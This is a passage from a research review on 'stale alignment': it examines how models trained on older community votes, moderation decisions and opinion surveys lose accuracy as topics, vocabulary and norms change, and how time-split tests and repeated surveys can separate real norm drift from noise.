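Combining the two approaches sometimes lowered scores. On r/Anarcho_Capitalism, the fine-tuned Llama model scored 76.7%, but only 66.7% when the prompt also named the subreddit. He and colleagues suggest that the name triggered older and sometimes outdated knowledge from the model's original training, which conflicted with what it had just learned. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 30 questions, so the gap may be only three answers. If this explanation is right, fine-tuning on a fresh archive may not be enough to prevent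 stale alignment, because the model still retains older knowledge of the community.

Relying on a model's general knowledge instead of an archive hasn't worked well so far. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell which comments 15 subreddits had valued, using comments in the top 5% by score and comments from the bottom 70%. The best fine-tuned model ranked a top comment above a lower one 74% of the time, compared with 62% for the best model that was prompted without fine-tuning. The prompted models tended to reject jokes, swearing and short replies that members had liked.

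The votes in that study date from 2016 and 2017. The fine-tuned models were trained and tested on votes from that period, while the prompted models had to predict the tastes of an audience from about a decade ago without that fine-tuning. Changes in norms since then could therefore explain part of the difference between them. Goyal and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to present-day communities.

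The table compares the age of the data in these studies and how each one separated training from testing.

| Study | Dates of the data | How it chose the test data |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Before 2023 | By post |
| Kumar and colleagues | Up to April 2023 | Random threads |
| He and colleagues | 2019–2022 | At random or by topic |
| Li and colleagues | 2022 | Also tested on January 2023 |
| Goyal and colleagues | May 2016–February 2017 | 20% of comments, not by date |

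Only Li and colleagues tested their models on votes from a later period. Goyal and colleagues considered their nine months of data too short for such a test.

Old data remain in use partly because newer data are hard to get. Kumar and colleagues and Li and colleagues both describe their Reddit collections, from early 2023, as the last that were public and licensed. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) still used the Stanford pairs, with their official splits, to train and test models. *CommunityBench* (2026), which tests how well models match the preferences of 6,919 communities, includes more recent data. It covers December 2020 to September 2025, which is long enough to compare earlier and later judgments.

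## Testing models trained on old judgments against later ones

Researchers can use a time-split test to check whether a community's old votes and removals still predict its current ones. They train a model on earlier judgments and test it on later ones. Most studies of community-trained models have instead used random splits, where researchers shuffle all the data and set aside a share, often 20%, for testing.

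Random splits tend to overstate how accurate a model will be on future data. Suppose a forum spends a week arguing about an election. A random split puts about 80% of that week's comments in the training data and the rest in the test data, so the same names, slogans and running jokes appear in both. After deployment, the model has to handle arguments that were not in its training data.

Random splits inflate a model's score more when the data are more closely linked. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured this effect on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Random splits raised scores by about 0.03 when models predicted which US patent applications would succeed. The increase was larger for a model that predicted which headlines news sites would place prominently. It scored 0.86 when headlines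 from the same copy of a homepage could appear in both the training and test data, compared with a more careful estimate of 0.75.

### A German newspaper before and during the pandemic

In *No Time Like the Present*, Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022) ran a time-split test on 256,173 comments that readers sent to one of Germany's largest newspapers between November 2018 and June 2020. Professional moderators checked every comment before publication and rejected 16,850 (about 6.6%). The data include the rejected comments, which are usually missing from Reddit archives.

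The researchers trained one classifier on comments from the first year and another on comments from all 20 months, then tested both on comments from the last eight months. The training sets were the same size and contained no test comments, but about a third of the second set came from the test period.

They scored the classifiers with F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged comments that moderators had rejected) and recall *R* (the share of rejected comments that the classifier flagged):

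$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Overall, the classifier trained on the first year scored 0.590 and the one with some newer training data scored 0.632, where a perfect score is 1. The table gives their scores by month.

| Test month | Trained on whole period | Trained on first year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.693 | 0.655 | 0.038 |
| December 2019 | 0.672 | 0.621 | 0.051 |
| January 2020 | 0.651 | 0.641 | 0.010 |
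| February 2020 | 0.636 | 0.593 | 0.043 |
| March 2020 | 0.642 | 0.525 | 0.117 |
| April 2020 | 0.617 | 0.532 | 0.085 |
| May 2020 | 0.624 | 0.537 | 0.087 |
| June 2020 | 0.572 | 0.473 | 0.099 |

Justen and colleagues conclude that the gap grew as the training data aged, but the monthly figures look more like a sudden jump. The gap averaged 0.04 from November to February and 0.10 from March to June, when the pandemic dominated the news.

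Both classifiers got worse over the eight months. The one trained on the first year lost 0.182, and the one that also had some newer training data lost 0.121, so the newer data prevented only part of the decline. The later comments may simply have been harder to judge.

The mix of accepted and rejected comments may also have changed between months. In June, the first-year classifier's F1 score of 0.473 was lower than both its precision (0.604) and its recall (0.605), which is impossible for a single class. The published scores are therefore probably averages over accepted and rejected comments, which can change with the mix. The gap between the two classifiers within a month is more reliable than changes across months, because both were tested on the same comments.

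In a second experiment, the researchers divided the data into five four-month periods and took 5,007 comments from each. They trained a classifier on each period and tested it on the other four. Scores fell by up to 0.31 on later comments, but little or not at all on earlier ones. The researchers conclude that a classifier can deteriorate significantly in as little as four months.

This asymmetry suggests that changes in norms were not the main cause. If moderators had begun to reject remarks they used to accept, a classifier trained on the new decisions should have made more mistakes on old comments too. Justen and colleagues suggest that news stories build on earlier ones, so later comments contain the old vocabulary as well as the new. "Corona" appeared 123 times in comments from January and February 2020, and 3,019 times in those from March and April. The classifiers relied on 3,000 common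 words and word pairs, so they could learn nothing about a word missing from their training data.

The researchers call a change in what moderators reject "real concept drift" and a change in what people write "virtual concept drift". These are close to norm drift and topic drift. They think virtual drift is more likely in comment moderation, although a new hate speech law or a stricter manager could cause real drift. Their scores cannot rule out that the moderators also changed their standards during the pandemic.

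A more sophisticated model may lose somewhat less accuracy over time, but the loss can still be large. Justen and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Florio and colleagues trained two classifiers of abusive language on Italian tweets from 2015 to 2017, then tested them on tweets from each month between September 2018 and February 2019. Over those six months, the F1 score of the classifier based on the language model BERT fell by 0.227, and that of a simpler statistical classifier fell by 0.284.

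### Worse than guessing on Stack Exchange

Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026), in *From Competition to Collaboration*, found an even steeper decline on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. They trained BERT to predict whether a question would be popular, using questions from April to July 2024 and labeling the top 40% by views as popular and the bottom 40% as unpopular. They then tested the classifier every week for a year. About 79% of that year's questions came from Stack Overflow, the network's main site for programmers.

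They measured its performance with ROC-AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen popular question higher than a randomly chosen unpopular one. If a classifier gives two popular questions scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two unpopular ones 0.6 and 0.2, it ranks three of the four popular-unpopular pairs correctly, so its ROC-AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average.

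The classifier started at about 0.76 and fell below 0.45 within 52 weeks. A version retrained every 13 weeks mostly stayed between 0.65 and 0.70. Each retraining added new questions and kept the old ones, so this version had more data as well as newer data.

At a score of 0.45, the classifier ranks the unpopular question higher in 55% of pairs. If the clues it had learned no longer carried any information, its rankings would be random and its score would be near 0.5, so at least some of those clues now predict the opposite outcome. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the decline was steady and 0.45 would be about two standard errors below 0.5 even in the smallest weekly test, which had about 750 questions.

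If a model trained on a community's judgments scores below chance on later ones, a norm may have reversed. For example, if members of a forum turned against sarcasm, a model that still rated sarcastic replies above plain ones would do worse than guessing when it compared the two. But a feature that the model uses to predict judgments can also start to predict the opposite while norms stay the same. Questions about a new programming tool might attract many people in its first months and hardly anyone a year later.

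Fono and colleagues blame shifts in content, and many of their examples of popular questions from May 2025 are about recent AI tools. View counts are also a poor measure of approval, because people usually open a question to solve their own problem.

### Losses from 1 point to 40

How quickly a model becomes outdated depends heavily on its task. The standard demonstration is an older study by Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early predecessor of today's chatbots, on eight tasks. To avoid mistaking a harder test for outdated training, they kept each test set fixed and changed the period of the training data. The loss from using data of a different age is then

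$$L(t' \to t) = S(t \to t) - S(t' \to t)$$

where *S*(*t′* → *t*) is the score of a model trained on period *t′* and tested on period *t*.

In one task, the model had to tell from a single tweet whether a US politician was a Republican or a Democrat. A model trained on tweets from 2015 had an F1 score of 91.4 out of 100 on tweets from that year and 48.4 on tweets from 2020, a drop of 43 points. A model trained on tweets from 2020 scored 78.0 on the 2020 test, so the outdated training data accounts for 29.6 points of the drop. The other 13.4 points are due to the 2020 tweets being harder to classify.

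The table shows the average loss for each step in time between training and test data, usually a year or two.

| Task | Points lost per step |
|---|---|
| Identifying a politician's party from a tweet | 7.72 |
| Identifying which of three outlets published an article | 5.46 |
| Deciding whether a name in a tweet is a person, place or organization | 0.96 |
| Predicting the star rating of a Yelp review | 0.26 |

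Over five years, the total loss ranged from about 40 points on the political party task to 1 point on the Yelp ratings task. Two of the tasks used tweets from roughly the same years, but the loss on one was eight times that on the other. How fast language changes on a platform is therefore a poor guide to how soon a particular model will become outdated.

The Yelp result is mildly encouraging for models that learn judgments of quality, but each rating came from the person who wrote the review, so the task did not test whether readers' standards had changed.

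Luu and colleagues did not try to separate changes in language from changes in which label is correct for a given text, but one of their results suggests that unfamiliar language was only a small part of the problem. Training GPT-2 on unlabeled tweets from 2020 before training it on labeled tweets from 2015 raised its score on the 2020 test only from 48.4 to 50.8.

### Tests on newer language models

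In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested how well 20 models could label Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 as hateful or not, without seeing any examples first. GPT-4o did best overall, but its F1 score on hateful posts fell from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022. Most models got worse at detecting hateful posts and better at recognizing non-hateful ones. The researchers argue that models rely too much on older meanings, for example by reading "gammon" as ham when it has become a political insult.

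Most of GPT-4o's decline probably comes from a drop in the share of hateful posts in the test data. FLAN-T5-small, a small model, caught no hateful posts in any year, but its F1 score on non-hateful posts rose from 0.67 in 2017 to 0.83 in 2022. If it labeled every post as non-hateful, then hateful posts made up about half of the 2017 test and less than 30% of the 2022 test.

F1 on hateful posts tends to fall when such posts become rarer, because false alarms then make up more of what a model flags. If GPT-4o had made errors at the same rates in both years, the smaller share of hateful posts alone would have lowered its F1 from 0.76 to about 0.64. On this calculation, it caught about 81% of hateful posts in both years, but it wrongly flagged about 36% of other posts in the later year, up from about 31%.

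Even that increase is not evidence of stale alignment. GPT-4o's training data run to October 2023, later than every post in the test. The labels also came from annotators hired or recruited for research, so they don't show what the subreddits accepted.

Another experiment by Di Bonaventura and colleagues isolates the effect of new words. They used 341 pairs of sentences that were identical except that one sentence replaced a word with a recent coinage, such as "doomscrolling", without changing the meaning. Six of the 20 models gave the two sentences different verdicts in more than 10% of pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 9.4%. New vocabulary can therefore cause errors even when the meaning of a comment and the norm stay the same.

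*SLM-Mod* (Zhan, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) used subreddit moderation data that would have allowed training on earlier comments and testing on later ones, but it did not report such a test. The data included 10,000 comments from each of 15 subreddits, posted between May 2016 and February 2017, and moderators had removed half of them. The researchers fine-tuned small language models on 80% of the comments and tested them on the other 20%. The best small model predicted the moderators' decisions correctly 77.9% of the time on average, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o without fine-tuning. On r/changemyview, the small models averaged 91%.

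These figures don't show how well old removals predict new ones, because the training and test comments came from the same nine months. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that norms may change and leave tests on later removals to future work. Li and colleagues did test on later data, but they used votes instead of removals and covered only the following month.

The comparison may even have penalized GPT-4o for following newer rules. Zhan and colleagues collected each subreddit's rules through Reddit's API, which supplies only the current ones. They asked the models to apply those rules to comments that moderators had judged seven or eight years earlier. The small models received the same rules, but they could also learn from their training examples how moderators had decided in 2016.

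A model's judgments can also change while the community's recorded decisions stay the same. On the same set of comments, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o identified 55.7% of those that moderators had removed, while the August version identified 44.7%.

### When a model learns the date instead of the norm

A model's accuracy could fall on later comments because of new norms, but also because of new topics, new words, a different mix of comments or the way researchers collected the data.

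Spangher and colleagues found this problem in their own study of how well models could predict which posts moderators would remove from nine subreddits, including r/funny and r/NoSleep. The removed posts came from an older collection that covered eleven months. The researchers gathered the kept posts separately, and these covered only one to six days in eight of the subreddits and a single day in the ninth.

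A mention of news from those few days was therefore a strong sign that moderators had kept a post. A model could learn to recognize posts from those days without learning what moderators objected to.

The researchers fixed this by sampling kept posts evenly across the same eleven months. Their main model's ROC-AUC fell by only 0.02 to 0.03, to about 0.81 on the humor subreddits and 0.88 on the subreddits with longer writing, so most of its accuracy had not depended on the date. The ROC-AUC of a simpler classifier that used only short strings of characters fell from 0.806 to 0.760 on the humor subreddits.

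In a random split, this flaw makes a model look more accurate than it is, but in a time-split test it could also make a community's norms look less stable than they are. The names and events from those few days would disappear from later posts, so the model could no longer use them to predict decisions. Its accuracy would then fall even if moderators decided exactly as before.

A post's date can also affect its votes and views. Spangher and colleagues found that the earlier of two answers to a question on Stack Exchange's mathematics site did better in 67% of pairs, while the longer answer did better in only 53%. A post's text can also show that it later did well, because people edit popular posts to thank their readers. The researchers removed phrases such as "thanks for the gold" from jokes before training.

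Fono and colleagues' view counts may have a similar problem. They adjusted the counts to make different weeks comparable, but in their 20 published examples from the extremes, all ten questions with very high adjusted views are from May 2025 and all ten with very low ones are from late September 2024. This suggests that the adjustment did not fully remove the effect of the date. If so, the classifier may have learned partly from signs of when people asked a question.

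### Judging the same comments again

Researchers could separate norm drift from these other explanations by asking a community to judge the same comments twice, several years apart. They would show current members or moderators a sample of old comments in their original context, without the original verdicts, and follow the same procedure as before. Because the comments would be identical, new topics or slang could not explain a shift in the answers.

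Such a test would also show how much of a model's lost accuracy was due to changed norms. Let *A*ᵢⱼ be the accuracy of a model trained on old judgments when researchers test it on comments from period *i* as judged in period *j*. The total loss between period 1 and period 2 then splits into two parts:

$$A_{11} - A_{22} = \underbrace{(A_{11} - A_{12})}_{\text{changed judgments}} + \underbrace{(A_{12} - A_{22})}_{\text{changed comments}}$$

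Suppose the model agrees with 80% of the original judgments on old comments, 74% of new judgments on the same comments, and 65% of new judgments on new comments. An ordinary time-split test would show a loss of 15 points. The new judgments on the old comments would show that 6 of those points came from changed judgments and 9 from changed comments.

Some of those 6 points might be noise, because members often disagree about the same comment even when norms haven't changed. Researchers would need a second comparison, in which different members judge the same comments only a few weeks apart. If the model also lost 6 points there, the first drop would not be evidence of norm drift.

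Asking the original judges again would show whether individuals had changed their minds, while asking current members would also include the effect of people joining and leaving. Current members are the better choice for a model meant to fit in with the community today. Leaving out comments about old news would also help, since a joke may seem unfunny years later only because nobody remembers the event.

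Ordinary archives rarely show moderators judging the same comment twice. Ye and colleagues rechecked 452,000 Reddit comments more than two months after people posted them and found that about 93% of the removals had happened within the first week. Moderators seem to rarely revisit old comments, so the fact that a comment has stayed up since 2016 is weak evidence that they would accept it today.

None of the tests described above had a community judge the same comments again years later. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) instead applied the same eight norms to comments from two periods. Most large subreddits share these norms, which include rules against bigotry and personal attacks. The researchers used classifiers and human annotators to estimate how many comments broke the norms in 97 subreddits in 2016–17 and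 in December 2020.

About 6% of comments broke at least one of the norms in the earlier period and about 4% in the later one, though the margins of error overlap. Moderators removed 4.9% of the violations in the earlier period and 10.5% in the later one. They may have become stricter, had better software for finding violations, or had easier violations to find. Showing today's moderators the comments from 2016–17 would help distinguish these explanations.

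The material for such a test already exists. The removal data from 2016–17 include the text of comments that moderators deleted, because the collectors saved comments as people posted them and checked a day later which ones were gone. Researchers could ask the current moderators of the same subreddits to judge a sample. They could also repeat Koshy and colleagues' survey on r/ChangeMyView with the original comments to get a second set of judgments from both users and moderators.

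## Surveys that ask people and models the same questions over time

Survey researchers often ask people the same questions again days or years later. The results show how much answers vary when nothing important has changed, and how well language models reflect real changes.

### Kidney choices repeated within two weeks

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependents and past violent crimes. The study had five sessions of 60 choices each, about 45 hours apart on average. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three sessions. The 132 who completed all five took just over eight days on average.

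Six cases appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients in a random order so that people would not recognize the repeated cases. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favored the same patient.

The researchers measured stability in two ways. One measure, response stability, is the share of times that a person gave their most common answer to a repeated case. Someone who saw a case ten times and chose patient A eight times would score 0.8. Someone who tossed a coin each time would score about 0.62 on average, because whichever answer came up more often would count as the most common. The 20% figure is therefore more than half of the roughly 38% that coin tossing would produce.

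Model stability compares the rules that people seemed to follow. For each person and session, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to the 60 choices. They then checked how often the models from two sessions agreed on 10,000 new pairs of patients, and corrected for chance:

$$\text{MS} = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here *p*_obs is the share of pairs on which the models agreed, and *p*_exp is the share expected by chance. If the models agreed on 80% of pairs and 50% was expected by chance, model stability would be 0.6. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, but the correlation with time was weak (−0.12). Sixty choices are also too few to estimate the weights of eight features precisely, so the models would differ somewhat even for a person who never changed.

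### Telling change from noise

A person can give different answers without changing their mind. Suppose someone always has a 90% chance of choosing patient A in a certain case. Two of their answers will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A real change of view would add to this disagreement as the gap between the answers grew:

$$\text{Change} = D_{\text{long}} - D_{\text{short}}$$

*D*_short is the share of paired answers that differ when people give them minutes apart, and *D*_long is the share that differ when they give them days or years apart. If both are 18%, there is no sign of change. If *D*_long is 25%, the extra 7 points suggest that some people's views have changed. The kidney study included both kinds of gap, because each case appeared twice within sessions of about 22 minutes, but its measure of response stability combines them.

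Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability was more than random noise. People were less consistent on cases they found difficult, when they weighed more features and, to a lesser extent, when they took longer to decide. But noise would produce much the same pattern, since a passing distraction can change a close decision more easily than an obvious one.

The researchers also split participants at the median of each measure. Of these, 147 were stable on both, 153 were unstable on both and 104 were stable on only one. Those with stable answers tended to rely more on their most important feature as the sessions went on.

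Among people who were unstable on both measures, the weights on different features seemed to shift a lot, and the total shift correlated with session number (0.74). But this total adds up squared changes, so it can only rise. It would grow steadily for a person who alternated between two rules, even if they ended with the rule they started with.

Instability also made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues report error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. The gap was 16 points for a small neural network trained on each person's own choices and 5 points for GPT-2 fine-tuned on everyone's choices together. In a separate analysis of networks trained only on the first session, the estimated starting error was about 14% for the stable group and 24% for the unstable group, an increase of 10 points, or about 75% in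 relative terms.

Part of this gap is unavoidable. If someone chooses patient A 80% of the time in a given case, even the best prediction will be wrong 20% of the time.

The growth in errors after training is better evidence of real change, because steady noise would keep the error rate constant. For the unstable group, errors rose significantly after training on three of the four sessions tested. Assuming the regression uses natural logarithms, it implies that errors for networks trained on the first session rose by about 4 points between the 10th and 240th later choices, compared with about 2 points for the stable group. Some people's decisions probably changed, but by much less than the overall instability suggests.

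Even a real change of this kind is not norm drift, because these were private judgments about hypothetical patients and individual changes can cancel out. Norm drift in a group with fixed membership requires more people to move in one direction than the other. Suppose 60 of 100 people choose patient A in one session. If ten of them later switch to B and ten of the others switch to A, a fifth of the group has changed its answer but the split is still 60 to 40. Participants had no obvious shared reason to move in the same direction within two weeks, though Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods.

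The 6% to 20% range gives a rough indication of how much disagreement might appear when a community judges archived comments again, even without drift. The figure for comments could differ, since people may find comments easier or harder to judge than kidney allocations.

### Which preference a model should follow

If someone's moral preferences change, a model could follow the earlier ones, the later ones, an average or something else. Keswani and colleagues argue that the choice depends on why the preferences changed.

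People who relied on fewer features in later sessions may have been tired. If so, their earlier choices would better reflect what they think when they consider all the information. But practice may also have helped them work out what mattered to them, in which case a model should follow the later choices.

People who remained inconsistent may not have formed a settled view, so the researchers suggest showing them more cases before training a model on their answers. If they instead prefer to weigh many factors each time, a model could follow their current preferences while pointing out the inconsistencies.

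Choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, so Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons. But the reasons people give can be unreliable too. When people rated how much each feature had influenced them, those with the most stable answers tended to report being influenced by more features than their choices reflected.

The later preference is usually the better choice for a model that joins an online community, because the model has to fit in with current members. This applies only if the community's judgments have really changed, but a method that favors the latest judgments can mistake noise for change.

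### Comparing models with successive national surveys

Surveys repeated over decades record changes in people's answers too large to be noise. The World Values Survey has asked people around the world about subjects such as religion, politics and ethics since 1981, in waves about five years apart. Most questions stay the same, so researchers can check which period a model's answers resemble.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, used 75 questions that appeared in all of the last three waves, which ran from the mid-2000s to the early 2020s. They asked models to estimate what percentage of people would choose each answer, then calculated an alignment score:

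$$A = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W_q}{N_q - 1}\right)$$

*Q* is the set of questions and *N_q* is the number of possible answers to question *q*. *W_q* is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of the model's distribution would have to move, and how far, to match the survey. If a question has three ordered answers and 20% of the model's distribution must move one step to match the survey, *W_q* is 0.2 and the score for that question is 0.9.

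GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 both matched the latest survey wave best. This is evidence against the simple claim that models reflect only older attitudes, but the way Liu and colleagues chose places to compare weakens it. They compared GPT-5 with only six countries or regions and DeepSeek-R1 with seven, selecting places where the model's score in the latest wave was within 0.02 of the score that the average answers of all countries would get. Models scored worse than that average in most countries, so this rule favored places where the fit in the latest wave was good. If the fit varies by chance from wave to wave, selecting places this way makes the latest wave look best.

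A model could also match recent waves without reflecting recent opinion in particular. If its answers are always fairly liberal and most countries have become more liberal, the latest wave will be closest to its answers.

### A blurred picture of 40 countries

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) is a more detailed test that compares Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus with surveys of 40 countries between about 1999 and 2023. Each country had at least three waves of data.

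The researchers combined the answers to ten survey questions into a position on a two-dimensional map. One axis runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from an emphasis on economic and physical security to self-expression values, which emphasize tolerance, participation and quality of life. They asked each model ten times for the distribution of answers to each question and placed the average on the same map.

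When a prompt named the country but not the year, the models' positions were on average 0.15 to 0.24 units from the latest survey. A typical country was 0.40 units from the center of the map, so the models captured much of what distinguishes one country from another. When the prompt didn't name a country, the models' positions were 0.49 to 0.62 units from the survey.

The table shows how the models handled change over time. The first three columns cover 36 countries whose values had clearly changed, and the last covers the ten whose values had moved steadily in one direction.

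| Model | Countries closest to latest wave | Average lag in years | Average lag in waves | Typical share of change captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% | 7.0 | 0.97 | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 42% | 6.0 | 0.89 | 58% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | About 57% | 4.5 | 0.67 | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | About 57% | 4.7 | 0.69 | 68% |

Daryani and colleagues conclude that models tend to lag several years behind the latest survey. But their measure of lag cannot be negative, because no later survey exists for a model to match. Any error that moves a model's answer closer to an older survey therefore counts as lag.

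Chance alone would produce a similar lag. Of the 36 countries, 14 had four waves of data and 22 had three, so a model that picked a wave at random would choose the latest for 30% of countries and be about 1.2 waves behind on average. Claude's lag of 0.97 waves has a confidence interval of 0.69 to 1.25, so Claude is not clearly better than random, while Gemini and Qwen are.

The models' errors were also large compared with the changes they had to detect. The Netherlands, for example, moved about 0.13 units per decade, less than the average error of the most accurate model. When the researchers averaged distances across all 36 countries, every model fitted the latest wave best and older waves progressively worse. The models therefore resemble recent opinion more than old opinion, but the study can't reliably show how many years behind they are.

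A clearer weakness is that models understate change. When the prompts named both the country and the year of each survey, the models' answers for the ten steadily changing countries shifted only 45% to 68% as far as people's actual answers did. But their answers for the four most stable countries shifted too far.

The models got the general direction of change roughly right for 83% to 92% of countries. But nearly all of the countries had moved toward secular and self-expression values, so a model could have scored well by predicting that shift for every society. To check for this, the researchers shuffled each model's changes between periods. If a model had captured when a country changed, its changes should match the survey better in their original order. Only Gemini passed in every version of the test.

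The models had even more trouble with six countries where values moved in one direction and then turned back sharply. The four models reproduced both the turn and at least half of the movement around it in only four of the 24 cases. A model that misses such reversals could be especially misleading about a community that became more permissive and then grew strict again.

Daryani and colleagues also report that naming the year made little difference to accuracy. They tested this directly by comparing prompts that named the latest survey year with prompts that named no year, but these should give similar answers anyway. Naming different years did change the models' answers, but not by enough.

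Other surveys don't show models getting steadily worse at matching newer opinions either. *SocioBench* (2025) tested how accurately Llama 3.3 predicted answers to two rounds of an international social survey, about a decade apart, in seven subject areas. There was no consistent trend across the areas. Accuracy was 1.95 percentage points higher in the later round for religion, for example, but 4.9 points lower for work.

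*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) reported less favorable results when it compared models with repeated surveys of people who work in security operations centers, where staff monitor computer systems for attacks. The models gave nearly the same answers each time but matched the professionals poorly in every year, and none tracked how the professionals' answers changed.

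Together, these studies suggest that models reflect fairly recent opinion, but only imprecisely. Even a model that perfectly matched the latest World Values Survey would not be up to date, because much of the survey's fieldwork took place between 2017 and 2020.

### Recent annotators or recent text

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why models might resemble recent opinion. The people who write or rate answers during training are alive today, and the internet contains far more text from recent years than from earlier ones. They did not test either explanation.

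*Value Drifts* (2025) is evidence against one version of the first explanation. It tracked the views that models expressed on topics such as abortion through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and then preference optimization, which includes DPO. Training the fine-tuned models on either of two popular preference datasets hardly changed the views they expressed, whether the researchers used DPO or one of two other methods.

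Ratings in those datasets are therefore unlikely to have given the models contemporary values. But people also write or select the examples for supervised fine-tuning, so they could have influenced the models' values at that earlier stage. The study also doesn't show that DPO can't change a model's values, because a community's votes may contain much stronger disagreements about values than these general-purpose datasets do.

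Attempts to make models imitate the past suggest that the date of the original training text matters. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that giving a present-day model examples of old prose did not make its writing consistent with the period. Fine-tuning the model on period text produced writing that fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell it from authentic text. The study tentatively concludes that a model may need to be trained on period text from the start.

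Researchers have since built such models. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) used Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on English text published before 1930. They caution that talking to Talkie doesn't establish what people of that time believed. Its sources include books, newspapers, patents and court decisions, which leave out most of what ordinary people said to one another.

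None of this work directly separates the two explanations. Researchers could do so by training otherwise identical models on text that ends in different years, then fine-tuning them all on the same examples. If the models still matched different survey waves, the difference would come from the text used before fine-tuning.

### Democratic lag

How up to date a model's values are could matter in court. Many legal rules depend on what a reasonable person would think or do, and judges often have to guess. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) proposes asking language models instead. Arbel used eight models to repeat three published experiments on carelessness, consent and contracts. The models reproduced the main patterns in ordinary people's answers, even where these differed from legal doctrine.

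Arbel warns that such models could create a "democratic lag", reflecting the majority opinion of the past because their training data stop at a certain date. A model trained before the #MeToo movement or the COVID-19 pandemic might misjudge what people consider reasonable today. Arbel suggests labeling each model with the date its training data end, avoiding subjects where attitudes are changing quickly, and retraining where necessary.

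Arbel does not measure this lag. The national surveys suggest that a date label would help only partly, because a model's answers can differ from those of any particular year even when its training data are recent. Arbel also found that the models were better at identifying which factors influence people's judgments than at estimating how large the effects are. A gradual change in norms may change only the strength of these factors, which the models estimated poorly.

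A model's lag also has to be compared with how out of date the alternatives are. When the US Federal Trade Commission reviewed its rules on "Made in USA" labels in 2020, it relied on a consumer survey that was about 25 years old. Even a model several years out of date might have helped the commission judge whether it needed a new survey.

### How far national surveys can speak for a forum

National surveys can't show how quickly a forum's norms change. Most of a forum's active members can change within months, while a country's adult population stays mostly the same from one year to the next. The surveys are also several years apart, which is too infrequent to detect a change as brief as the apparent rise in preference for humor in US political subreddits in late 2020.

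The World Values Survey questions used by Daryani and colleagues also concern personal values, such as the importance of God, trust in strangers and whether abortion is justifiable, rather than expectations about how to behave in a particular group. A change in national attitudes toward abortion might affect what people argue on r/ChangeMyView, but it would not show whether they still expect every direct reply to challenge the original post.

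The findings about models may transfer a little better. If a model understates two decades of change in countries that people have written about extensively, it will probably have trouble with changes in a subreddit that few outsiders have described. The security survey fits this expectation, since it covered a specialized group and the models matched its responses poorly. But none of these models had trained specifically on the group's archive, so the surveys don't show how much such training would help.

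The method is well suited to forums. Moderators could survey members every year on whether the same sample of archived comments would be acceptable.

Repeated surveys are also more reliable than memories of what a community used to be like. Mastroianni and Gilbert, psychologists cited by Yakura and colleagues, found that people consistently believe others have become less kind and honest. Yet people's ratings of the morality of their own time have stayed fairly stable over years of surveys. Longtime members who say that a forum has become worse could be making the same mistake.

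## Mathematical models of a system that follows moving norms

Repeated surveys can show how far a model's answers lag behind people's, but they leave out the model's effect on those people. Someone who asks an assistant for advice every day may change their views as a result, and the assistant may then learn from the changed views. Researchers have described this loop with equations, which show what follows from a set of assumptions but not how fast real norms change.

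### One person, one assistant and a moving target

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a Google DeepMind paper, modeled a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. *V* stands for the values a person holds and *M* for the assistant's estimate of them. *E*, the environment, is the set of values that would currently serve the person best. For a single person and assistant, the equations are

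$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \alpha\,(M - V) + w\,(E - V)$$

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = \lambda\,(V - M)$$

The person moves toward the assistant's estimate at rate α and, by learning from experience, toward the environment at rate *w*. The assistant updates its estimate at rate λ.

Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", though they acknowledge that this use of the term may not be standard. In their equations, α is how strongly the assistant influences someone's values, whereas alignment usually means how well a system follows them. Their finding that more "alignment" leaves people worse off therefore means that people are worse off when the assistant influences them more.

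Suppose the environment moves in one direction at a constant speed *v*. The gaps eventually stop changing, so *V* and *M* must also move at speed *v*. Putting *v* on the left of the second equation gives *v* = λ(*V* − *M*), so

$$V - M = \frac{v}{\lambda}$$

In the first equation, *M* − *V* is then −*v*/λ, which gives *v* = −α*v*/λ + *w*(*E* − *V*). Rearranging this gives the person's gap to the environment:

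$$E - V = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

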